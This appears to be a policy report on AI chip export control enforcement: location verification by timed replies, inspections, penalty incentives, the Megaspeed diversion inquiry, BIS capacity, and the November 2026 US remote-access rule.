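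The basic system would cost little. Transformer reports IAPS estimates of less than a million dollars for the software update, plus 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. American prosecutors say that the Super Micro scheme alone diverted about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The estimates leave out the staff needed to find out why chips stop responding. With millions of chips, that staff could easily cost more than the landmark servers.

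Nvidia also disputes that the problem is large enough to justify the effort. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases had found diversion of less than half a per cent. But those cases include only the smugglers who got caught, and half a per cent of 20 million chips would still be 100,000. If those were H100s, they would be three times as many as a developer needs to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

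### Back doors and foreign trust

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, written when the bill first appeared, argued that tracking would create new security holes and mostly burden companies that already follow the rules. Lava's discovery in October 2026 partly supports the security concern. The company found the B300s through a widely used Nvidia monitoring tool that many operators had left open to the internet without a password, so anyone could read each chip's exact model and identity number. Lava counted more than 12,000 chips at nearly 300 organisations worldwide this way, and also found a flaw that let an outsider crash the monitoring. Nvidia has since fixed that flaw.

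The case is a warning about monitoring software in general, though the tool was not a location check and operators were partly at fault for failing to lock it down. A timed reply needs only a random number, a signature and a clock, so it gives an attacker much less to steal than a program that also reports temperatures and memory use. To keep the risk low, regulators could ask Nvidia to offer the location check separately from the rest of Fleet Intelligence.

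In 2025 China's cybersecurity regulator made a more serious accusation, summoning Nvidia to answer questions about back doors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied with the slogan "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*. The American bill seems to have added to Chinese suspicions. Nvidia has treated talk of tracking and back doors as the same commercial danger, because both make foreign customers trust its chips less.

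Supporters reply that a location check would be public and documented, whereas a back door is hidden. Nvidia has published the code of the Fleet Intelligence program so that customers can inspect it, and the program can't switch off a chip or change how it works. This answers the accusation of hidden access well, but customers still have to trust the software inside the chip. A foreign buyer who fears that tracking will lead to remote control can also cite IAPS's 2024 paper, which proposed location checks and suggested that regulators might remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places once other mechanisms existed.

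If buyers lose trust, some may turn to Huawei, and American officials would know less about the world's compute than before. This risk is limited for now because Chinese chips remain behind Nvidia's in quality and quantity. It is greater for government and military customers, who have good reasons to keep their locations private, and for buyers in countries that already worry about depending on American technology.

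Three design choices can reduce this risk. Each makes the system slightly harder to run but considerably easier to defend abroad. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed letting a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China, which is less intrusive than letting the US government look up any chip. The landmark servers could belong to several companies in different countries, so that no single government or firm collects all the replies. The servers could report only whether a chip passed, and release the exact delay only if it failed.

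### Software checks, inspections and records

Timed replies are only one of the ways to find out where a chip is, and each has a different weakness.

| Method | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | Large numbers of newer chips that are switched on and connected | Silent chips, stolen keys |
| On-site inspection | Offline sites, silent chips, suspected cheating | Labour and cost; operators who know the date in advance |
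| Video inspection | Lower-risk sites that are expensive to reach | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| Inventory and transfer records | Chips in transit, storage or repair; older models | False or outdated entries |

CSET found timed replies more cost-effective than physical inspections, but concluded that the best system would probably combine timed replies with a small number of inspections. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend keeping on-site visits for high-risk exports, because the visits are effective but take a lot of labour.

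Inspection is the better choice where a network check is impossible or unwelcome. For security reasons, some data centres have no outside connection, so a visit is the only direct test. An inspector can also establish which building a chip is in. But the visit has to be unannounced. Rehman objects that the "periodic" audits in the House text would give an operator time to rearrange the evidence.

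A surprise inspection alone would not have exposed the dummy servers and copied labels in the Super Micro case. An inspector could identify a dummy by plugging a laptop into the local network and sending the server a random number to sign, since a dummy has no chip to sign with. The inspector would need to test only a random sample of servers. If 5 per cent of the servers in a hall were dummies, a sample of 60 would include at least one about 95 per cent of the time.

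The other methods depend on records of who has each chip. When a chip doesn't reply to a server, the server's operator can't tell whether the chip is in Shenzhen, under repair or thrown away. CNAS suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership. An investigator could then ask the last registered owner where the chip is, and an owner who had sold it without notice would already have broken a rule.

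Suppose a neocloud in Johor has 10,000 recent chips and 9,900 of them reply within five milliseconds. The records show that 60 of the other 100 are back with the server maker for repair. That leaves 40, or five ordinary eight-chip servers. An official could call the operator about those, and send an inspector if the explanation was poor or the number grew the next month. The records cut the official's alarms from 100, most of them false, to 40. Because of the timed replies, the official doesn't have to take the operator's word for all 10,000 chips.

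The Commerce Department could write this combination into its rules even if the final law accepts any single mechanism. It could require timed replies from chips that support them, transfer records for every controlled chip, and inspections of offline sites and of operators with too many chips that don't reply. Companies that export only older chips would then not need to build new software, and Nvidia would mostly need to extend a tool it already has.

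## Getting firms to comply and telling whether they do

Companies that helped design these checks may still carry them out badly, or not at all. A provider that turns away a suspicious customer loses the sale, and a less careful competitor may get it. The provider also pays for the check, while the benefit goes to the whole country. If officials rarely find out who skipped a check, a provider can expect to get away with skipping one.

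Complying can mean giving up large sales. *Inside Job* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that 5% of what the server maker Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from an alleged front company for smuggling chips to China. Sales staff have a strong incentive not to ask questions about a customer that large, even though the company's lawyers may sincerely support the rule.

The "knowledge" test for liability also gives sellers a reason not to ask about ownership. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'-Based Enforcement* (2025) explains that the test covers "an awareness of a high probability" of a violation, but a seller that never collects ownership records may never see the signs of one. Requiring sellers to ask closes that gap better than punishing knowing violations more harshly.

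### What each incentive is likely to achieve

A fine deters a firm that cares only about money if:

chance of being caught × fine > profit from the sale

The maximum civil fine for an export violation is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is greater. If a server maker's profit is 10 per cent of the price, the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of being caught is above 5 per cent. For a chip designer with a profit of 60 per cent, that chance would have to be above 30 per cent.

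David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that these fines were too low to deter violations, according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*. *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push* reported that he suggested starting fines at four times the transaction's value, but cautioned that companies should not be discouraged from reporting their own violations. Fines at that level would halve both break-even chances of being caught, to 2.5 and 15 per cent. Nobody knows the real chance, and few violators pay the maximum.

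Fines work best on firms with assets and a reputation to lose. A shell company can close and leave nothing to collect, and an employee may not care much about a fine that the employer pays. Prosecuting individuals reaches both the people behind shell companies and the employees. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling.

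The best-known of these prosecutions is the Super Micro case. One of the three defendants, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the company. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself, which said the alleged conduct broke its rules. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, has pleaded guilty, and Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin reported in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Taiwan has separately indicted nine people over server exports, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

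Two details of the Super Micro indictment matter for designing incentives. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reports that an auditor who should have been inspecting the buyer was instead enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for. A scheme therefore needs someone independent to repeat a sample of the audits. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* reports that about a fifth of the shipments by value went out in the few weeks before a planned licence requirement. Announcing a control months ahead gives smugglers, as well as honest firms, time to prepare.

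Losing the right to buy or export chips would put a small neocloud out of business, so it will take that threat seriously. Nvidia has less to fear, because cutting it off would hurt thousands of its customers and much of the American economy. Smaller sanctions, such as compulsory outside audits or a temporary ban on sales to one country, are more believable against a firm of that size.

Rewarding good records with faster approval could matter more than any fine to a neocloud that competes by getting new chips first. But BIS would need enough licensing staff to do this, and its 2027 budget request does not address the existing backlog of applications, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. A clean record may also mean only that nobody has inspected the firm. Fast approval should therefore depend on passing surprise inspections and expire if the inspections stop.

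If the law protected honest reports, firms would mostly report mistakes, such as misreading who owns a customer. BIS already treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce a fine. Full immunity would go too far, since a firm could make a prohibited sale and then confess. A fair compromise is to waive the fine when a firm promptly reports an honest error, but make it give up the profit.

Whistleblowers are the best source on deliberate violations, because insiders may be the only people who see them. Egan and Heim suggested paying whistleblowers, as banking law does. A December 2022 law entitles people who report money laundering to between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties the government collects, if these exceed $1 million. Under the same terms, the $95 million that BIS fined the design-software company Cadence in 2025 would yield an award of at least $9.5 million. A percentage is worth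 nothing if the violator is a shell company with no money, so a compute scheme could also pay a fixed sum for information that leads officials to missing chips. It would also need a safe way for a reseller's employees abroad to report.

### What happened with banks

Egan and Heim recount that American banks were required to report large cash transactions starting in 1972, but regulators did not enforce the requirement for more than a decade and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash transfers and paid a $500,000 penalty. Other banks' reporting then rose sharply, and customers began trying harder to avoid the reports.

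The penalty was only about 0.04 per cent of the unreported money, so its size can hardly explain the change. Banks had learned that the government would now prosecute, and the publicity was embarrassing. In the formula above, the chance of being caught had gone up. Egan and Heim conclude that a compute regulator should be willing early on to impose substantial penalties for deliberate violations, while coaching firms that are trying to comply. If a regulator only coaches in its first years, firms may conclude that the rule is optional.

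Compliance has since become expensive. Egan and Heim give estimates for 2022 of $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide, from surveys by LexisNexis Risk Solutions. The company sells compliance products to banks, so it benefits if compliance looks expensive. Its next surveys estimated $206.1 billion worldwide and $61 billion in the United States and Canada together. Costs are unlikely to have fallen by a quarter worldwide in a year, so the surveys are probably not comparable.

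The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 11 banks' accounts in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). Direct compliance costs were about 2 per cent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and under 1 per cent at each of the three largest. This is better evidence than the surveys, though it covers very few banks. It supports the small cloud companies' complaint that fixed costs fall hardest on them.

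Banks and investigators disagree about how useful suspicious-activity reports are. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). At the median bank, about 4 per cent of these reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. But investigators may search the database of reports years later without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office estimated that 72 per cent of staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true, because the database can be useful even if investigators never open most of its entries.

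A compute regulator would have far fewer reports to handle, so it could tell each provider what happened to its report. Providers would then learn which warning signs matter, and would have less reason to do as banks do and report anything doubtful.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, rents out Nvidia chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*, which draws on Reuters. Growth this fast should prompt a supplier to ask where the money came from, but it also makes the company a very attractive customer.

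American investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which the company denies. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the investigators are also examining whether Megaspeed let Chinese companies use chips in its data centres over the internet. Such rentals were generally legal before the remote-access rule, so proof of rentals in 2025 would not by itself establish a violation.

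Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises a timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an on-site check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, and the two departments announced no charges.

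They did not disclose which rooms or sites the agents saw in June, whether anyone counted chips, or what the agents concluded. Singaporean police have no authority in Malaysia, where Megaspeed has a subsidiary, so a joint check in Singapore could not have covered all of the company's hardware.

Megaspeed said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it within six months and found no violations, according to NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties*. It did not say how many chips it owned or what BIS had examined. On 12 November 2026 it announced that it had hired a US law firm to make a full inventory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed also says that Singapore closed its inquiry without action, but Singapore's prime minister said in late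 November that the inquiry was continuing, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*.

Nvidia visited 12 facilities in three countries and declared in November 2025 that everything was where it should be. Bloomberg analysed trade records and found 50,000 more chips than Nvidia had reported to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. Asked about the gap, Nvidia said it had since checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but it gave no numbers. Two of the eight data-centre operators on Nvidia's list said they had none of Megaspeed's hardware.

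Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, nevertheless said in October 2026 that the company had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips (Asianet Newsable, *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Counted All GPUs At Firm Under Probe*). At the Senate hearing on 3 December, he said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but acknowledged that smugglers had taken other Nvidia chips to China (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He also testified that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed because the firm had seemed unwilling to let it inspect some chips still in their boxes (Malaysiakini, *Nvidia*). If Nvidia could not open every box, it is hard to see how it could have counted every chip.

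It is also unclear what being on the "no sell" list meant. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newest chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after Nvidia put it on the list. Megaspeed may have bought them through other companies or under earlier orders. A supplier's ban is only useful if it also binds the distributors and server makers further down the supply chain.

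No company or government has published a complete list of Megaspeed's chips and their locations. Investigators may know more than they have disclosed, but in November 2026, after months of trying to find out, Malaysian officials still didn't know whether Megaspeed's subsidiary had sent any hardware abroad. At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren cited reports that Megaspeed's chips had turned up in Shanghai (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Matching a serial number from one of those chips to Nvidia's sales records would provide much stronger evidence than anything Nvidia or Megaspeed has said in public.

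BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the on-site check. By then, news of personal ties between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive had turned the case into a political scandal, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about the delay (The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)). Listing a company doesn't require proof of a crime, so BIS could probably have acted earlier. But in late 2025 the Justice Department had asked BIS to pause its work, and prosecutors sometimes have good reason not to alarm a suspect.

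Experts also disagree about how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that it would barely affect Megaspeed's purchases because BIS left out a provision covering goods made abroad, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replied that a separate worldwide rule already covers the advanced chips, and that BIS will now deny Megaspeed licences by default. If this is right, the omission matters mostly for less advanced chips.

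### Whether BIS can do the work

The bureau's penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. A few large cases account for much of the increase. Cadence's $95 million penalty made up 88 per cent of the administrative penalties, and that case was about software, not smuggled chips. Indictments and arrests are a better guide to how much more work the bureau did, and they rose only from 112 to 162.

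BIS carried out 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, for all kinds of controlled goods. Officers posted abroad did about 88 per cent of them. The bureau's budget papers indicate that there were 25 such officers, which would mean an average of about 65 checks each. At that pace, one officer would need about ten weeks to visit the 12 Megaspeed facilities on Nvidia's list. Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove put the number of officers at 11, which would mean an average of almost 150 checks each.

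The whole bureau has $235 million for 2026, less than a third of the value of the chips that Megaspeed imported in that one month of 2025. It has asked for $450 million for 2027 (Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). That would pay for about 290 more agents and 40 more officers abroad. A Senate Appropriations Committee bill would provide $414.2 million. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*.

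Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that enforcement agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines each year. That may persuade a budget committee, but fines are a poor measure of an agent's work. Judging agents by fines favours cases against rich companies that keep good records over cases against small resellers that disappear, and it gives agents no credit for preventing violations.

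More staff will not help if senior officials hold them back. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's general counsel called Kessler about the Megaspeed inquiry in late summer 2025, and that within weeks BIS staff needed Kessler's approval to contact Nvidia. It is not known whether the call led to the restriction, and BIS says it follows the rules in all enforcement. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has accused Kessler of helping Nvidia get around the rules, which the department denies (International Business Times' *The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts* (2026)). Such disputes would be easier to settle if officials had to record every contact with a company involved in an open case and share the record with an inspector general.

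### Indicators for judging a scheme

The five indicators below can each be misleading, but they come closer to measuring whether a scheme works than counts of penalties and inspections, which measure how busy an agency is.

| Indicator | Encouraging result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chips accounted for | Nearly every chip sold has a confirmed location | The operator's own list leaves out some chips |
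| Time to detect a mismatch | Days or weeks instead of years | Mismatches that nobody finds don't count |
| False alarms | Few honest customers face an investigation | The checks are too weak to catch anyone |
| Reports acted on | Most reports lead to a decision | Officials count a form letter as action, or providers report only obvious cases |
| Business moved elsewhere | Honest customers stay | Smugglers leaving looks like a loss, and firms may blame the rule for sales they lost for other reasons |

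The share of chips accounted for depends on which total inspectors measure against. If an operator lists 100,000 chips and inspectors find them all, they have accounted for 100 per cent of the list, but only 67 per cent of the operator's purchases if sales records show that it bought 150,000. Inspectors should therefore take the total from the makers' and distributors' records, and use the operator's list only to find the chips.

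To measure detection times and false alarms, officials need tests in which they already know the right answer. They could have someone pose as a suspicious customer, or remove a few chips from a cooperating operator's site without telling the inspectors, and see how long detection takes.

Officials can use random audits to estimate how many violations the ordinary checks miss. If auditors choose 100 customers at random and find no violations, officials can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of all customers are breaking the rule. This assumes that the auditors would recognise a violation if they saw one, and that customers can't refuse inspection.

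## The US remote-access rule of November 2026 as a test case

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in another country. The United States had restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022, and since late 2023 it had required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, quotes the analyst Paul Triolo as saying that data centres in Southeast Asia could legally buy the chips and rent them to Chinese companies. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips while demand in China fell, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

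The remote-access rule closes most of this gap. Its official text uses "super intelligence", or "SI", for what others call AI. The US government adopted the term after President Trump signed an executive order in September (NPR, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

### What the rule requires

Anyone exporting advanced chips, or servers that contain them, now needs a BIS licence if they know the chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A restricted company is one with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. The limit equals 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 of its B300s, by the National Law Review's calculation. It applies to the computing power that restricted companies can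 use, including at linked sites, not to the data centre's total capacity.

The supplier obtains records of customer checks from the data centre. These must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day explains that when a shipment needs no licence, the supplier must warn the recipient that renting to restricted companies above the limit would later require a licence.

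The rule also covers indirect access. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), it can apply when a data centre's customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

The exemption for chips used only to recommend products or content requires that the arrangement be reported to BIS. WilmerHale notes that a system that also generates new content doesn't qualify.

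Separately, shipments of advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these five countries. About 40 others already had a similar requirement, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt as long as the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on each transaction. The report includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the TPP, according to the National Law Review.

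Published accounts disagree about when the rule took effect and about the United Arab Emirates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the rule effective on publication in the Federal Register, on 19 November 2026. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reported it as in force three days earlier, when BIS had only released the text. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reported a 90-day delay, but that applies only to data centres that were already serving restricted companies.

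BIS's summary of the rule lists five countries newly subject to a licence requirement, and the UAE is not one of them. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), BIS kept the UAE's existing licence requirement, with exemptions for approved buyers, when it improved the country's trade status in July. Holland & Knight, however, describes the requirement as new.

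### A data centre in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor with 5,000 H100s. One tenant, registered in Singapore with a parent company in Shanghai, has rented 1,000 of them since the summer. Those chips total about 15.8 million TPP, so the data centre is over the limit even though four-fifths of its chips serve other customers.

| Who | What they must do | By when |
|---|---|---|
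| Data-centre operator | Hold a BIS licence, or stop serving the tenant at this level | 17 February 2027 |
| Supplier with chips on the way on 19 November | Complete the delivery under the old rules | 19 December 2026 |
| Supplier with a new order | Obtain the operator's customer checks and get a licence | Before shipping |
| Tenant | Tell the operator who owns it and whom its models serve | In time for the operator's application |

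Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that the operator must have the licence by the deadline and that an application is not enough. The operator could instead cut the tenant to 757 chips, just under 12 million TPP. That would probably remove the need for a licence, but BIS has not expressly defined the "significant volume" of computing that triggers the 90-day duty. It is also unclear whether the computing of separate restricted customers is added together. If a second Chinese company rented 100 chips at the same site, a cautious operator would cut the two to a combined 757.

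The Chinese-owned tenant also makes it harder for the operator to buy chips for anyone else. If the operator orders 500 more for a Malaysian bank, the supplier needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. As BIS has written the rule, the supplier also needs the remote-access licence, because that requirement depends on whom the data centre serves, not on who will use the new chips.

If the tenant arrived in December, the operator would not get the 90-day period. BIS treats the change to a restricted use as a transfer of the chips within Malaysia, so the operator would need the licence before giving the tenant access to all 1,000 chips.

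If the operator had an American parent company, it could receive new chips without the Malaysian licence. Its supplier would have to report a December shipment by 4 January, the first business day of the next month. But WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign data centres that American companies run, so the operator would still need a licence to serve the Chinese-owned tenant.

Nvidia had set a looser condition earlier in November. It told data-centre operators that 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. The Johor operator would easily meet that condition but still be well over the US limit.

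### Drafting first and consulting later

In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and WilmerHale reads this unusual wording as evidence that agencies disagreed about issuing it. According to Global News, Trump acknowledged tension between the Treasury and the Commerce Department, and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS now has to interpret a text that other agencies drafted, issue licenses under it and enforce it, which is a poor start for a rule with so many undefined terms.

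NPR reports that the administration had resisted new limits on foreign access until the scandal over Jensen Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Huang resigned from Nvidia the week before BIS released the rule and returned a week after its release.

The best argument for acting without warning is that buyers would have used a consultation to stock up. This argument applies well to the five-country licence, because chips that reached Malaysia before 19 November did not need one. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case described such a rush before an earlier control. The argument is weaker for rentals, because the rule does not permanently protect existing contracts. A Chinese company that hurried to sign one would have gained only a few months of computing.

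Secrecy also gives companies less opportunity to weaken a draft, and Nvidia had already shown how hard it could lobby. But secrecy may only delay their opposition. In its last days in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Nvidia attacked the rule as "drafted in secret", according to TechTarget's *Biden's AI diffusion rule met with heavy backlash*. Four months later, amid protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The remote-access rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

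The government had time to consult. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad for years, and the House of Representatives had voted in January 2026 to give BIS power over the practice. Without revealing the number or the date they had in mind, officials could have asked cloud companies how they measure each customer's share of a cluster, or how they would count customers who share one.

Those conversations would probably have exposed the counting problem in the Johor example. They might also have shown that many existing contracts don't entitle a data centre to ask about its customers' customers, a problem Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raise. Consultation might also have revealed a side effect on Israel. The rule tightens controls on chips that foreign factories make for outside designers, to stop Chinese companies from having their own AI chips made abroad. Holland & Knight point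 out that Israeli designers of advanced chips can't qualify as "authorized" under the new terms, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

Law firms have published the most detailed criticism of the rule. They advise the companies that must comply, so they have some reason to emphasise its difficulties. But several firms independently found the same gaps, and readers can check most of them against the rule's text.

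### The dispute over legal authority

BIS has power over exports of goods, software and technology, and it used to advise that renting out computing capacity was none of these, so the rule applies the licence requirement to the chip instead of the rental. This works well for new sales, since BIS has long required a licence when an exporter knows that the buyer will use controlled goods for a forbidden purpose.

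Chips already in Johor are harder to bring under the law. When the operator assigns them to a new Chinese-owned tenant, they stay in the same racks under the same owner. BIS relies on its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use within a foreign country. That argument is reasonable, but it brings BIS close to regulating the service itself.

BIS has the weakest case against tenants who were already using the chips before 19 November. The chips, the operator and the use all stayed the same that day, so there was no obvious export or transfer to license. WilmerHale observes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. An operator that continues without the licence will "face future export restrictions", which reads more like a threat to withhold new chips than a penalty for breaking the law. That threat may be enough, because a neocloud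 that can't buy the next generation of chips will soon lose its customers.

The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could regulate remote access alongside exports, issue licences for it and impose penalties. The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, had told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes 15 years of attempts by BIS to clarify how its rules apply to cloud computing.

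Agencies often ask for clearer authority without conceding that they have none, so BIS's earlier support for the bill doesn't prove that it lacked the power. The bill has not become law, and if the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The AI Overwatch Act is closer to passing because senators put a version of it into the annual defence bill. According to Mondaq, the act would write controls on advanced chips into statute, making them harder for a president to relax. Global News describes a related Senate proposal that would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. Letting Congress review sales would not by itself give BIS power over rentals. The act will help the remote-access rule in court only if its final text expressly covers remote access or endorses the rule.

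### Whether some rentals were already illegal

BIS also says that it banned some of these rentals in 2023. Its rules from that year require a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with a headquarters or parent in China. BIS wrote in the preamble to the new rule, quoted by Holland & Knight, that this control "has never been limited" to companies that receive the chips. BIS also considers chips to be "for" a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing.

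The Johor tenant uses a fifth of its data centre's chips, so it falls outside this older control. If it had rented 1,000 chips in a data centre with only 1,500, a supplier who knew of the arrangement would have needed a licence, even in 2024. If a company broke this licence requirement, BIS advises it to report itself.

BIS is right that the licence requirement based on a company's headquarters dates from November 2023, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* confirms. The dispute is over whether "for" includes someone who only rents. The National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services, and mocks the new reading as a retroactive ban. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

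BIS (2026) issued guidance in May that did not clear this up. The bureau told exporters to keep seeking licences for chips meant for companies headquartered in China, but it also assured "bona fide" data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules that they did not have to stop ongoing activity. A company that BIS accuses over a 2024 contract could cite this assurance and the bureau's older advice on cloud services.

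The answer could matter to the Megaspeed inquiry. If BIS's reading is right, evidence that a single Chinese company used most of one of Megaspeed's data centres might point to a violation even if no chip ever went to China. Other companies that follow the advice to self-report may be confessing to something that was legal, but if they stay silent they may lose the leniency that BIS gives for voluntary disclosure. BIS would probably learn more if it offered not to penalise past rentals when companies disclose who their customers were.

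### How good the design is

The threshold is low. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, each customer could have received 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. The National Law Review also notes that guidance from May 2025 directed exporters to look at data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 758 H100s, roughly the new limit, draw only about one megawatt before cooling. A low limit suits BIS's aims, but it becomes stricter with each generation of chip, and four of Nvidia's newest GB300 racks are enough to cross it. BIS should regularly review whether it wants the limit to tighten in this way.

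Uncertainty about how to count chips is a bigger flaw than the threshold itself, because two careful operators could read the rule and reach opposite conclusions about whether they need a licence. If 20 unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 40 H100s at one site, they rent 800 in total. The operator needs a licence if BIS counts the start-ups together, but not if it counts each one separately.

The customer checks are the best part of the design. A data centre might ignore a questionnaire from a distant regulator, but it will answer a supplier that can withhold its next shipment. The presumption of knowledge also removes much of the incentive to avoid asking about ownership. Since the checks cover control as well as formal ownership, a Chinese company can't easily avoid the rule by spinning off a subsidiary.

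The duty to look at customers' customers is much harder to carry out. A Singaporean software firm might rent 1,000 chips in Johor and sell its chatbot to thousands of businesses, a few of them Chinese. The firm "provides" a model to those few, so the data centre may need to know about them, even though they use only a tiny part of the computing power. BIS could solve this by counting only the share of the chips that serves restricted companies, or by exempting small users of a finished model.

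Honest operators bear an avoidable burden because they must obtain a licence within 90 days, not just apply for one. BIS already has a backlog, and the new rule adds to its workload every covered shipment to five countries. An operator could apply in December with complete records and still have to turn away a tenant in February because BIS had not read the application. BIS could let operators who apply on time continue serving customers until it decides, and reserve the power to stop service to a dangerous customer at once.

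Enforcement will be strongest against the big suppliers, which have American assets and need BIS's goodwill. WilmerHale notes that BIS can tell individual companies they need a licence for particular customers or places, so it can respond quickly to a tip. But a data centre could hide who owns a tenant or understate how many chips the tenant uses, and the supplier's file would look complete. Catching this would take random audits and usage records from the cluster itself.

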